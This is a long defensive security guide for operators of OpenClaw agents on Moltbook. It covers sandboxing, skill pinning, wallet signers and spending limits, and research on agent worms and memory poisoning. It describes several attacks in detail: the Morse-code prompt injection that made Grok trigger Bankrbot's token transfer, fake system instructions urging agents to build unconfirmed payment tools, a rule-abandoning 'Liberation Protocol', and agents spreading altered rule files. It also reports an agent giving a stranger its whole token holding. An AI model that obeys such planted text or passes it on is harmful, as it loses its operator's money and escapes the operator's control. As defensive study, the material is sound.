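A typical attack uses the network twice, first to fetch the malware and then to send out the stolen data. An allow-list for outgoing connections can stop both. The operator should enforce it outside the sandbox, where a hostile command can't change it. The list also has to cover name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numeric address, because attackers can hide stolen data in them.

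The list gives little protection against sites where anyone can publish or receive data. ClawHavoc's Windows malware came from GitHub, and Unit 42 describes a group of skills that sent stolen cryptocurrency keys through Telegram. Many operators instruct OpenClaw through Telegram, so they can't block it completely. They can let the Gateway connect to Telegram while blocking commands in the sandbox from doing so.

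Commands need their own allow-list. Some products instead block suspicious words. KimiClaw's web page, for example, rejects messages that mention certain sensitive files. Wang, Gao and colleagues showed how weak keyword filters are by disguising commands with simple encodings, or assembling them from pieces so that the forbidden words never appeared. An allow-list avoids that problem because it blocks any command that isn't on it.

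Even a short list of permitted programs that look harmless may let an agent do almost anything, because some of those programs may be able to run arbitrary code. If the list includes Python, the agent can run any Python program. Package managers can run scripts that come with the packages they install, and some text editors and file-search tools can start other programs.

The operator can get around this by allowing specific tasks rather than general programs. An agent that needs to back up its notes could have a script that copies one folder to a fixed location. The script must be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the agent could replace its contents and still pass the check. An agent that writes and runs its own code can't work within such a list, so the operator has to rely mainly on its sandbox and connection limits.

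The way an agent starts a program can also let an attacker run commands. Agents often pass a whole line of text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Suppose a travel skill takes the name of a city from an email. A shell treats certain characters as an instruction to run a second command, so an attacker can put those characters and a command in the email in place of the city. The shell will run that command before the travel skill starts. If the agent's software instead passes the program and its arguments separately, the skill receives the attacker's text as a city name rather than a command.

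Li and colleagues tested the difference with 200 skills that their scanner had flagged for possible flaws. They put a harmless test command in outside material and had an agent use the skills. The command ran with 48.5% of them, nearly always in the agent's own shell. When the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that passes arguments separately, the command ran with only 5.0%. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and a newer one might refuse more of these commands. Passing arguments separately would still help, because it works even when the model fails to detect the attack. It also protects an operator who has installed only skills written in good faith, since the travel skill could be exploited even if its author meant no harm.

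### Pinning skills to a reviewed version

An operator who wants a skill should choose and install it personally, then pin it, which means keeping one reviewed version until someone has checked another. This takes five steps:

1. Download the complete skill without running it.
2. Read all of it, including the written instructions and any scripts. The backdoor that Koi found in working code would have escaped a reader who checked only the installation steps.
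3. List every address the skill contacts and every file it downloads. Save reviewed copies of those files where possible.
4. Record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
5. Put the skill in a folder that the agent can read but not change, and turn off automatic updates.

The agent's software should load only skills whose hashes match the record. This makes it harder for a stranger to persuade the agent to save a new skill or edit an old one. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried instructing the agent to protect its memory and identity files, which blocked most hostile changes but blocked legitimate ones almost as often. Locking the folder avoids relying on the model's judgement.

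Pinning can't control what a skill fetches while it runs. The fake financial adviser could have kept the same files and still changed its recommendations every day. To prevent this, the operator has to block the publisher's site or reject the skill.

Pinned software can also miss security fixes. On ClawHub this seems to matter little, at least for flaws in the outside components that skills rely on. When Li and colleagues rechecked the known flaws six months after their first scan, skill developers had upgraded or removed the faulty component in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version. An automatic update would usually have brought in new, unreviewed material without fixing the old flaw.

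Few operators can review a large skill properly. If a skill is too long to read or contains code that nobody involved understands, operators can write a few lines of their own instructions instead or do without it.

### One install request on three machines

Suppose a commenter on Moltbook recommends a skill for summarising long threads. The skill's only prerequisite is a program that collects passwords and keys, sends them to the commenter and adds a scheduled task to restart itself. The agent tries to follow all of the skill's instructions.

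The first agent runs on its operator's laptop without a sandbox. The program has the same access as the operator, so it can read documents, logged-in browser sessions, wallet files and the agent's API keys. It can also try to reach other devices on the home network. Deleting the skill does not remove the scheduled task, and the operator can no longer trust the laptop.

The second agent runs in a container with the home folder shared and an open internet connection. A program written for macOS won't run there, because Docker containers on a Mac run Linux, but a short script can copy the same files. Passwords in the system's own password store are safer because they are encrypted and code in the container can't use the system to unlock them. If the container can write to the home folder, the script can also add a line to a file that the laptop runs whenever its operator opens a terminal. The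 attacker's code will then run outside the container, even if the container has no flaw. Sharing the folder read-only would prevent that, but the script could still steal the files.

The third agent runs on an isolated virtual machine that holds no secrets. The machine can connect only to Moltbook and the model provider, so the download from the commenter's server fails. If the hostile script is inside the skill itself, it can run, but there is nothing private for it to read and it can't contact its owner directly. It can still post on Moltbook under the agent's name and use up the model budget.

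| | Laptop, no sandbox | Container with home folder shared | Isolated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and wallet files | Stolen | Stolen if in the home folder | None there |
| System password store | At risk | Mostly protected | Nothing in it |
| Agent's API keys | Stolen | Stolen if in the home folder | Kept outside, though the script can use the services |
| Hostile code after the skill is deleted | Can remain | Can remain if the folder is writable | Can remain until the operator restores the machine |
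| Repair | Wipe the laptop and replace every credential | Replace exposed credentials, and wipe the laptop if the folder was writable | Restore a clean copy and remove any bad posts |

The third result depends on where the keys are. In the gardening agent's configuration, a small program adds the Moltbook key to each request. That program can run on the agent's own machine as long as the agent has no command line. If the agent can run commands, a hostile script might read the program's files, so the program has to run on a different machine. The same applies to the model provider's key.

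OpenClaw's own sandbox, set to "all" with its other settings at their defaults, would be much safer here than the container with the shared home folder, because the script would have no access to personal files or the network. But the Gateway and its keys would still be on the laptop, so a single flaw in the container could expose them and everything else there.

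## Handling requests for wallets, payments and API keys

A stranger can take an operator's money without running a program on the agent's machine. An agent that controls a wallet can send the payment itself, and an agent that can read a key can paste it into a reply. How much the operator can lose depends on what the stranger asks for.

### What each request gives away

A cryptocurrency wallet holds keys rather than coins. The coins are entries in a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and anyone with the private key can sign instructions that move them.

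| Request | What the stranger gains | What the operator can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Public address | On most blockchains, a view of the balance and past payments, and a place to send things | Nothing, though a new wallet has a new address |
| Private key | Everything in the wallet, now and later | Nothing, except by moving the funds to a new wallet before the thief does |
| One signed payment | The amount of that payment | Usually nothing, unless the recipient sends it back |
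| Standing approval | The right to withdraw up to the approved amount at any time | The approval, but not past withdrawals |
| API key | Use of a service in the owner's name, within the key's rights | The key, but not the bill or the loss of data |

An agent can give out a public wallet address if its operator wants to receive money. But Moltbook ties each claimed agent to an X account, so a reader may learn from the address how much money a particular person's agent holds.

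Many tokens let their owner give another address, the "spender", a standing approval to withdraw them later without asking again. Trading services use these approvals so that customers don't have to sign every step, and some ask for an unlimited amount. No money moves when the agent grants the approval, so the request can look harmless. Sometimes the agent only has to sign a message, which the spender can submit to the blockchain later. BNB Chain's signing software for agents won't sign one type of message that permits a transfer unless the developer opts in, and it limits how long signatures stay valid.

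Approving a service to move tokens is risky even if the service is honest. In a monthly report on cryptocurrency thefts, Nominis (2026) describes an attacker who took about $1.88 million in May 2026, mainly from users on BNB Chain, without access to their wallets. The users had approved a service that didn't check its inputs properly, so the attacker could use their approvals to take the tokens.

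The harm a leaked API key can do depends on what the key permits. A thief can run up a bill with a key from a model provider, and may be able to place ruinous orders with a key to a trading account. The operator can cancel either key in a minute, but first has to learn that it leaked. Some agents on Moltbook put OpenAI keys in private messages, which anyone who found the site's open database could read.

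### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

On 4 May 2026, an X user took tokens from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot, without obtaining the wallet's private key. Grok answers people who tag it in public posts on X. Bankrbot, an agent from the company Bankr, reads posts on X and carries out financial commands written in plain language. Bankr opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with Bankrbot, so Grok had one.

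Bankr had seen the danger a year earlier. *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*, a 2025 article reposted by CoinGlass, reports that Grok's wallet had collected over half a million dollars in fees from tokens Bankrbot created after exchanges with Grok. Bankr's founder, known as "Deployer", stopped Bankrbot from responding to Grok because Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". Bankr's developers later rewrote their agent and left out the block on responding to Grok.

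CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly widened its right to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message on X that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok translated the message in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send three billion DRB tokens to the attacker's wallet.
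4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

Translating Morse code is an ordinary task for a chatbot, and Bankr built Bankrbot to act on posts from a wallet's X account. The mistake was to treat everything an account posts as its owner's decision. That assumption is fairly safe when a person runs the account, but Grok will repeat text that strangers give it. As in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, a stranger's request gained authority by passing through a trusted agent.

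The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X account within minutes, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds came back and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the token's holders. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. Operators can't count on a similar recovery because, according to Rivera Campos's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026), the money came back only after DRB holders tracked down the attacker's real identity.

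Reports disagree on several points:

- **The membership token.** CryptoSlate says the attacker found it already in Grok's wallet, while Rivera Campos says the attacker sent it there. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also says the attacker sent it, but one of the two articles it draws on is by Rivera Campos, so this is little extra confirmation.
- **What the token did.** Rivera Campos writes that it removed the wallet's standard transfer limits. CryptoSlate is more cautious and doesn't treat the token as the whole explanation.
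- **The value.** CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, Rivera Campos $150,000 to $174,000, and Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* about $210,000. The price of DRB fell sharply when the attacker sold, so the estimate depends on when someone checked it.
- **Who controlled the wallet.** Bankr says that it holds no keys and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. A developer whom Cryptoast quotes says Bankr had operational control, and Base, the network that carried the transfer, says in its documentation that Bankr manages the keys of wallets it provides to agents. Whoever held the keys, Bankrbot could evidently trigger a transfer.

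If the attacker did send the membership token, that transfer raised the wallet's privileges. Anyone who knows a wallet's public address can send something to it, so a wallet's rights should never depend on what it contains.

CryptoSlate also suggests controls for each step. The table combines its suggestions with Bankr's own measures.

| Step | Control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet gains wider rights | Only the owner can change them, through a separate login | The owner must know the wallet exists |
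| Grok reads the Morse code | Software decodes and checks the text before Grok replies | Attackers can choose another encoding |
| Grok posts the command | A filter removes payment commands from replies | Commands can take many forms |
| Bankrbot accepts the reply | Bankrbot ignores Grok, or ignores all commands in X replies | A block on Grok leaves other chatbots usable |
| Bankrbot sends the tokens | A payee list, a spending limit or a person's approval | The owner may not have turned it on |

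Bankr has restored a stronger block on Grok. Bankr's developer also pointed owners to existing controls, including keys with limited permissions and a list of IP addresses allowed to use a key. Neither would have helped, because the command came through a post on X rather than an API key. Turning off commands in X replies would have stopped it, but an owner had to select that setting, and Bankr had created Grok's wallet automatically.

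Default limits protect wallets that nobody looks after. According to Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, wallets now start with a limit of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, however a command arrives. At that rate, it would take 310 days to remove $155,000. The payee list is still off by default.

### A $320 request and the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Payment limits also catch an agent's own mistakes. According to ForkLog, on 20 February 2026 the OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave his trading agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the task of turning it into $1 million. Strangers created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and the agent received a stock of these tokens. An X user then asked it for 4 SOL, or about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent them all of its roughly 52 million LOBSTAR tokens.

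The blockchain records the transfer, but the value of the tokens is uncertain. Pash estimated it at about $450,000 and ForkLog at about $250,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. A large sale of a thinly traded token pushes down its price, so the recipient probably couldn't have sold all of them at the quoted price.

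The cause is also unclear. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) says a session crash erased the agent's knowledge of its balance, so it mistook its entire holding for a recent purchase. Whale Alert reports that observers suspect a decimal or interface error. Under both explanations, the agent chose to grant a stranger's plea but sent the wrong amount.

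A $500 limit per payment would have blocked this transfer but allowed a correct donation of $320. A list of approved payees would have blocked both. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses the Grok and Lobstar Wilde cases to explain a system that compares an agent's recorded payments with limits its operator has registered. The result depends on the recipient and the amount, so the system doesn't have to determine how anyone persuaded the agent or whether the payment was a mistake.

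### Offers that lead to a wallet or key

Many strangers offer the agent something rather than asking it for money. An account called BobVonNeumann presented itself as an agent on Moltbook and recommended a ClawHub skill, bob-p2p, that promised a marketplace where agents could buy services from each other. Somalkar and Regalado (2026), in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, report that the skill told agents to:

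- store the private key of a Solana wallet in an unencrypted file
- buy a token called $BOB
- send all payments through servers that the skill's publisher controlled

The publisher also offered an image-generation skill, which the researchers suspect served to build trust.

Somalkar and Regalado, of the security vendor Straiker, call the marketplace a scam. They found that the wallet that created $BOB had also funded the wallet behind the payment servers, so one person or group probably controlled both. An honest marketplace with its own currency might show the same link. But the one payment server still online listed no services, so an agent that bought $BOB would have found nothing there to spend it on.

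ClawHub judged *Bob P2P* less harshly. In April, the skill carried a warning there about suspicious patterns. An audit on 10 May found that it was consistent with its stated purpose but required full authority over a wallet and could spend tokens without clear limits. ClawHub later advised using it only with a dedicated wallet holding little money. Even this assessment is enough reason for the operator of an agent that reads Moltbook to refuse the skill.

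The skill doesn't seem to have spread far. All $BOB tokens together were worth about $2,400 in February, and in April the listing seems to have shown about 1,700 downloads but only one installation. Somalkar and Regalado don't identify any victims.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes another account, on Moltbook, that claimed its human abused it and promised to share his Ethereum key in revenge. The account's other threads contained fake system instructions telling agents to create a tool for transferring cryptocurrency and set it to make payments without confirmation. Some agents warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs found no confirmed loss and doesn't claim to know whether a person or an agent designed the scheme.

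Even without the second step, the post could harm an operator, because an agent that tried to use the advertised key would be attempting theft in its operator's name. Leaving payment tools out of an agent's configuration isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands and read a private key can build a transfer tool itself, as the post instructs.

To accept an offer of free model access through a stranger's server, like the one 10a Labs found on Moltbook, an agent changes the address to which its software sends model requests. The stranger then receives the agent's whole context with every request, including its instructions, the operator's messages and any email or file it has just read. If the software still attaches the operator's own API key, the stranger gets that too. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the stranger's server decrypts the requests.

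The stranger can also change the model's replies. A reply may contain a tool call, and the agent's software cannot distinguish a call the model produced from one the server inserted, so the stranger can use any tool the agent has. Training the model to resist prompt injection does not prevent this, because the server can replace the model's answer.

To prevent this, the operator should store the provider's address in a file that the agent can't change and block connections to other model services. Some legitimate companies also pass requests on to several models and can technically read the traffic. Operators who use one should choose it themselves and check its terms, as they would for any company that handles their email.

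### Keeping keys and payment decisions outside the agent

The most important control is to keep signing outside the agent. The agent requests a payment by naming the payee, amount and currency. A separate program, the signer, holds the private key and decides whether to sign. Base's documentation describes wallets that let an agent request transactions "without ever seeing the private key". A stranger then can't talk the agent into revealing the key, and a home-made transfer tool can't use it to sign payments.

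This protects the key but not the money, as the Grok theft showed. The signer also needs rules, which ordinary code can check in this order:

1. Is the request a plain payment? If it is an approval or anything else, refuse it.
2. Is the payee's address on the operator's list?
3. Is the amount within the limit for one payment?
4. Would the payment push the total for the last 24 hours over the daily limit?

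The operator should get each payee's address directly from the payee, not from the agent. Otherwise a stranger can pose as a supplier and claim that its address has changed, a common trick in invoice fraud. If the agent needs to approve others to spend its tokens, the operator should keep a separate list of allowed spenders. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, lets operators restrict both who an agent can send transfers to and who it can approve to spend its tokens.

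The agent must not be able to change these rules. Circle emails a code to confirm each new rule, which is a good safeguard unless the agent can read that mailbox. Bankr imposes a waiting period on its payee list, which could give an operator time to notice an addition.

Services that don't use a blockchain usually rely on API keys, and a key with few permissions limits what a thief can do. Anchorage, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, recommends starting with read-only keys, using separate keys for internal and external transfers, and never letting an agent approve withdrawals. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* describes a read-only setting that disables transfers and trades but is off by default. An agent that only reports prices should have this setting on.

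A key should also expire soon after it is issued. If a stolen key works for only an hour, the thief has to act fast or steal another. This protection fails if the agent also holds the credential that renews the key, so a separate program should handle renewal.

A broker is a program that adds a key to the agent's requests without showing it to the model, like the small program that handles the gardening agent's Moltbook key. It needs three restrictions of its own:

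- It must tie each key to one service. If the agent can choose where a request goes, a stranger can have the broker deliver the key to the stranger's own server.
- It should remove keys from the answers it passes back, because some services repeat part of a request in their error messages.
- It should allow only the operations the agent needs and cap their cost, since the agent can misuse a key it can't see.

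The signer and broker should record every refusal, because a refused payment to an unknown address may be the first sign that a stranger has persuaded the agent to send money. Meow's *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps*, which describes the company's banking controls for agents, argues that a log that includes refused operations is more useful than one that records only successful ones. Like the other companies in this part, Meow is describing its own product, so an operator should attempt a small forbidden payment before relying on any of these controls.

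### Calculating the largest loss

An operator can work out the most a thief could take before anyone notices. Let B be the wallet's balance, L the daily limit and d the number of days until the operator discovers the theft and stops it. Then:

largest loss = min(B, L × d)

| Balance | Daily limit | Days until discovery | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $200 | 2 | $400 |
| $300 | $200 | 2 | $300 |
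| $5,000 | $500 | 2 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $200 | 14 | $2,800 |
| $5,000 | None | Any | $5,000 |

Part of a day counts as a whole day because a thief can spend the full limit in the first minute. An alert for every payment can bring d down to 1 but no lower. If the limit resets at midnight, a thief can take $200 at 23:59 and another $200 two minutes later. A 48-hour period can include parts of three calendar days, which raises the two-day loss from $400 to $600. A limit over any 24-hour period, like Bankr's, avoids this.

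Lowering only the limit on single payments doesn't reduce how much a thief can take. With limits of $20 per payment and $200 a day, a thief can still take $200 a day, but needs ten payments, which gives the operator more chances to notice. Ripple's *Policy best practices* recommends also capping the total an agent can ever spend. A total cap of $250 would reduce the $400 loss in the first row to $250.

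The formula works only if all money leaves through the signer, and a standing approval lets money leave without it. Suppose a wallet holds $5,000 of a token and has a $200 daily limit, and a stranger persuades the agent to approve unlimited withdrawals. The approval moves $0, so a signer that checks only amounts will allow it. The stranger can then withdraw the whole $5,000 at once, because the token's program carries out the withdrawal without going through the signer. If the operator tops up the wallet before cancelling the approval, the stranger can take that money as well.

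Pausing the signer won't stop these withdrawals. The operator has to cancel the approval, which requires a signed transaction, so the operator may need to lift the pause briefly. A safer rule is to reject all approvals, or to count each one as a payment of the full approved amount. Under the second rule, the signer would reject an unlimited approval and count a $50 approval against the day's $200 limit.

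An attacker can also steal money by taking over the wallet of a listed payee. Suppose this happens to a data supplier that the agent pays every day. The supplier's address is still on the list, so the signer allows the payments. The daily limit still applies, but the payments look normal, so the operator may take much longer to notice. If the operator notices only at a monthly review, d is 30 rather than 2, and with a $200 daily limit the thief could receive the entire $5,000. Setting a separate limit for each payee reduces the possible loss. If the supplier normally charges $3 a day, a daily limit of $5 caps the 30-day loss at $150.

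Someone who steals a private key can sign payments with other software, which bypasses every rule in the signer. They can then take the whole balance, whatever the daily limit.

A wallet's balance is the most dependable limit on losses. For an agent that buys data for $3 a day, $50 lasts over two weeks, and a thief can take no more than that through an approval, a compromised supplier or a stolen key. The operator should refill the wallet by hand, because automatic top-ups would let a thief keep withdrawing. Prepaid credit limits losses from API keys in the same way if the service stops when the credit runs out. Some services let customers run up a debt or charge their card automatically, so the operator should check those settings before sharing a key.

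## Handling requests to join a group or campaign

Requests to join a group or campaign are usually attempts to influence what an agent says, votes for or writes into its own files. Keeping a small balance in the agent's wallet limits what a stranger can steal, but it doesn't limit this influence. The church that approached Tenable's researcher wanted newcomers to run an install command, but an agent can also join a group without running anything.

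### What joining involves

In practice, "joining" means one or more of four actions, listed here from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Action | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for the group's posts | Withdraw the votes, if the site allows it | Other agents have already read posts that the votes pushed up |
| Posting a message of support | Delete the post | Copies and replies, which readers can trace to the operator |
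| Changing a personality or memory file | Notice the change and restore a clean copy | Whatever the agent did while it followed the changed file |
| Adding a scheduled task that fetches the group's instructions | Delete the task, then check everything the agent could change | Unknown, because the instructions may have differed at each visit |

The last two change the agent itself. OpenClaw reloads its saved files every session, so an agent that records its loyalty to a movement in its personality or memory file will read that line in each later session as part of its own instructions. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* therefore applies Willison's lethal trifecta to lasting corruption of an agent's instructions as well as to data theft. Zenity Labs had already shown that text injected into OpenClaw could create a permanent backdoor and eventually give an attacker full control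 of the machine.

A scheduled task is worse because the stranger can replace the instructions at any time. The stranger might use the group's page to request a poem every day for a month and then request the operator's files. An operator who read the page on the first day would have seen only the request for a poem. The stranger doesn't have to persuade the agent again, or even contact it, so the task amounts to lasting remote control. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that such a task still works after the operator disables the agent's command line, because the agent only has to open a web page.

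Models may also be more likely to follow instructions in scheduled task files than in other files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested three unnamed agent frameworks and found that hostile text worked more often from heartbeat and task files than from personality or memory files, perhaps because the software passes heartbeat text to the model as if a user had just typed it. Zha and Wang haven't published the rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

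### How recruiters appeal to agents

Permiso, an identity security company that has since joined Okta, documented many of the known appeals. Its *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* describes what the company found after assigning an agent called Rufio to hunt for threats to other agents.

Some accounts claimed authority they didn't have. One published an "Agent Trust Index" with invented statistics, and another used the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Others relied on urgency. For example, one account marked its posts as critical while promoting a cryptocurrency to push up the price.

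Claiming that a post is popular can make it popular. Zenity Labs found a post about collecting karma that included, from the start, a claim that it was highly upvoted. Other agents then voted for it, and Zenity Labs thinks the claim caused the votes. That is plausible, but nobody posted the same text without the claim for comparison, and some of the votes on Moltbook could have come from one person's bots.

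Appeals to a shared identity as agents suit Moltbook particularly well. Permiso found two accounts spreading a "Liberation Protocol", text meant to make models abandon their rules. Zenity Labs reports that posts about agents awakening or developing a self also drew many replies. It suggests one reason is that OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." In July 2026, over 90% of the 533 OpenAI agents active on an unsanctioned message board at its height joined a collective attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

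Appeals to grievances against operators seem to have worked less well. The account that accused its human of abuse and promised his Ethereum key got less engagement than the posts about karma and awakening. Zenity Labs suspects the account was targeting the smaller group of agents with cryptocurrency tools.

Neither company reports how many agents did what a recruiter wanted. Zhang and colleagues classify 31.9% of the attacks they found on Moltbook as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection, and conclude that social engineering works far better, but these shares mainly show what senders tried. A group may also have no real members. Tran cites research that traced most of the prompt injection observed on Moltbook to a single actor.

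The operator's rule should let an agent discuss a group and tell the operator about an invitation, but forbid it to join, vote or campaign at an outside account's request, however good the reasons sound.

### Whether warnings help

Some agents recognised these appeals and publicly called them out. Agents commenting on the post that claimed to be popular called it a trap for collecting karma and explained why it worked. Others told readers not to process the cryptocurrency instructions from the grievance account, and one noted that the instructions could spread like a worm.

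The best evidence on whether such comments help comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They built a private copy of Moltbook and connected five OpenClaw agents to it, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities. During a heartbeat, each agent read a post that recommended software with a known security flaw, promoted a cryptocurrency service with a hidden weakness, or cited an academic paper that didn't exist. The researchers then asked the agent for help with the same subject, without mentioning the post.

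When a moderator wrote the post and every comment agreed with it, the agents gave misleading answers 47% of the time on average. Adding at least one doubting comment sharply reduced this rate, even when the post was from a moderator. Removing the moderator's authority while keeping the comments unanimous had a smaller effect.

The agents' personalities also mattered, with the one configured as bold misled 61% of the time and the sceptical one 17%. An operator can make an agent more sceptical by changing a few lines of text, though even the sceptical agent was sometimes misled. Web search barely helped, lowering the average only to 44%. The agents didn't always use it, and it couldn't have exposed the cryptocurrency services' weaknesses because the services were fictional.

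This experiment tested false information rather than invitations, and the doubting comment was already there when the agent arrived. On a live network, the first agents to read a post may see no warning, and a recruiter with many accounts can outnumber it with comments that agree with the post. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* also cites Manik and Wang's finding that Moltbook posts containing instructions attract more replies that enforce norms. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents that read those replies behave differently.

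Warning others also carries risks. Permiso reports that Rufio's warnings almost immediately drew prompt injection attempts, including one from the fake Altman account that tried to make Rufio delete its account. An agent that quotes a hostile message in a warning also exposes others to that message. It is safer for the agent to report the post to its operator, who can decide whether to warn anyone.

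### How a post gets into an agent's memory

The same researchers then tested whether the bad information would last. After the heartbeat, they gave the agent some unrelated tasks and asked it, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned. They opened a new session and asked for help on the subject of the post. In one version they had sent the agent directly to the misleading post, while in the other the post was one of 20 in a growing feed.

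| What the user asked the agent to save | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting, as a casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Useful findings from a full review of the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

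Each rate appears to come from 45 runs (five agents on nine cases), so the small differences in the last two columns mean little. Even so, an ordinary request to save the day's notes can clearly lead an agent to treat a stranger's claim as its own knowledge. In the new session, web search reduced the highest rate from 75.6% to 42.2%, a larger improvement than in the original session.

An operator who never asks OpenClaw to save notes may still be at risk, despite the zeros in the first row, because OpenClaw can also be set to save notes by itself before it compresses a long conversation. The researchers tested one small model on a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. The same model judged whether the answers were misleading, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments. A fix proposed in February removes some heartbeat messages from the session's record, but network visits still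 need an isolated session with its own memory.

### What altered files do to later behaviour

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues tested the effects of altered memory files, altered identity files and hostile skills. They ran 88 cases on each of four models, 12 with the agent's files intact and 76 with something altered, and repeated everything five times. The average rate of harmful actions rose from 24.6% with intact files to 74.4% with altered memory, 68.3% with a hostile skill and 64.3% with altered identity files. Claude Opus 4.6 was again the most resistant, but altered memory still raised its rate to 44.2%.

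The alterations worked by making a harmful request look normal. In one case, the agent had a false memory that the business regularly issued batches of refunds. When later asked in a message for the usual refunds, the agent paid them without checking. In another, the owner's profile listed an attacker's address as the place to send backups. The agent still knew its keys were sensitive but believed its owner had approved the destination.

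Depending on the model, agents accepted 87.5% to 100% of the false memories and 65.4% to 96.2% of the identity changes. The researchers sent these as direct messages through Telegram, which operators also use to give instructions, so a forum post would probably succeed less often.

A checklist that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to follow before acting lowered the rate of harmful actions from 89.2% to 17.5% after its memory was altered, and from 85.4% to 9.2% after its identity was altered. The checklist helped much less against hostile skills.

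### How a request spreads between agents

An agent that joins a group may recruit others. Researchers first demonstrated this with self-copying prompts in 2024. *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes how an instruction hidden in a document spreads from the agent that reads it to the other agents in the same system. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) summarises two other early results. In a simulation with up to a million agents, one hostile image in a single agent's memory eventually reached all of them. In a test with email assistants, each compromised assistant could infect 20 more within one to three days.

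*AgentWorm* extended such tests to OpenClaw. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to change the file containing its own operating rules. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent made the change, acted on it after a restart and later passed it on.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 56% |
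| Nemotron 3 Super | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% |
| All five | 63% |

The compromised agent could try up to three times, which raised DeepSeek's rate from 54% to 78%. Recommending a skill worked best, at 82%, but the researchers seem to have installed the skills in advance, so that figure wouldn't include the decision to install one. Plain messages succeeded 55% of the time and web pages 51%.

None of the agents repaired itself. In a separate test, the altered file survived five restarts in all 90 trials. The researchers also followed chains of up to five agents. Chains that relied on plain messages averaged three agents, because each agent made the request less forceful when rewording it. Some agents refused to carry out the hostile instructions but still passed them on, so an operator who sees no damage can't assume the agent is clean.

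Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far such a request could spread among 40,000 agents. Suppose a compromised agent reaches k others in each round, each complies with probability p, and operators clean a share c of the compromised agents per round. Early on, the number of compromised agents is multiplied each round by:

(1 + kp)(1 − c)

The spread dies out only if this is below 1, which requires c > kp/(1 + kp). With k = 5 and Kimi's 40%, operators would have to clean more than two-thirds of compromised agents every round. If each agent reached only one other, 29% would be enough. The model can't predict a real outbreak because it assumes that all agents are equally connected and equally susceptible, which isn't true of Moltbook. But it shows why occasional cleaning fails and why it helps to limit how many agents a compromised agent can reach.

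Zha and Wang got a request to spread through three agents, including across different frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. Both models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but they are old, and the researchers don't say how many trials they ran. Their test of permissions is more useful. Disabling messaging stopped the agent from spreading the request but left it compromised, while disabling file writing stopped it from retaining the request but still let it spread the request. With both disabled, the agent neither retained the request nor spread it.

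These were all laboratory tests. Zenity Labs saw attempts on Moltbook that might have spread this way, but it couldn't verify that any succeeded.

### Controls on files, schedules and votes

An operator can make the personality, rules and heartbeat files read-only to the agent by giving them to a different user account. Unlike an instruction to protect the files, this doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The agent can write proposed changes to a separate file for the operator to review. The operator also has to remove the agent's ability to create cron jobs, since these can run without the heartbeat file. OpenClaw's sandbox blocked the attack completely in the *AgentWorm* tests, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had turned on the controls that would have stopped the spread.

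Memory is harder to lock because an agent needs to update it. Zha and Wang recommend accepting only entries in a fixed format, so that a free-form summary never becomes trusted memory. The gardening agent's list of post numbers already works this way. If an agent needs longer notes, it can put them in a waiting file with their dates and sources. The operator then decides what to keep, using information the model lacks, such as whether the business ever issued regular refunds. Keeping old copies of the memory file makes unexpected changes easy to find.

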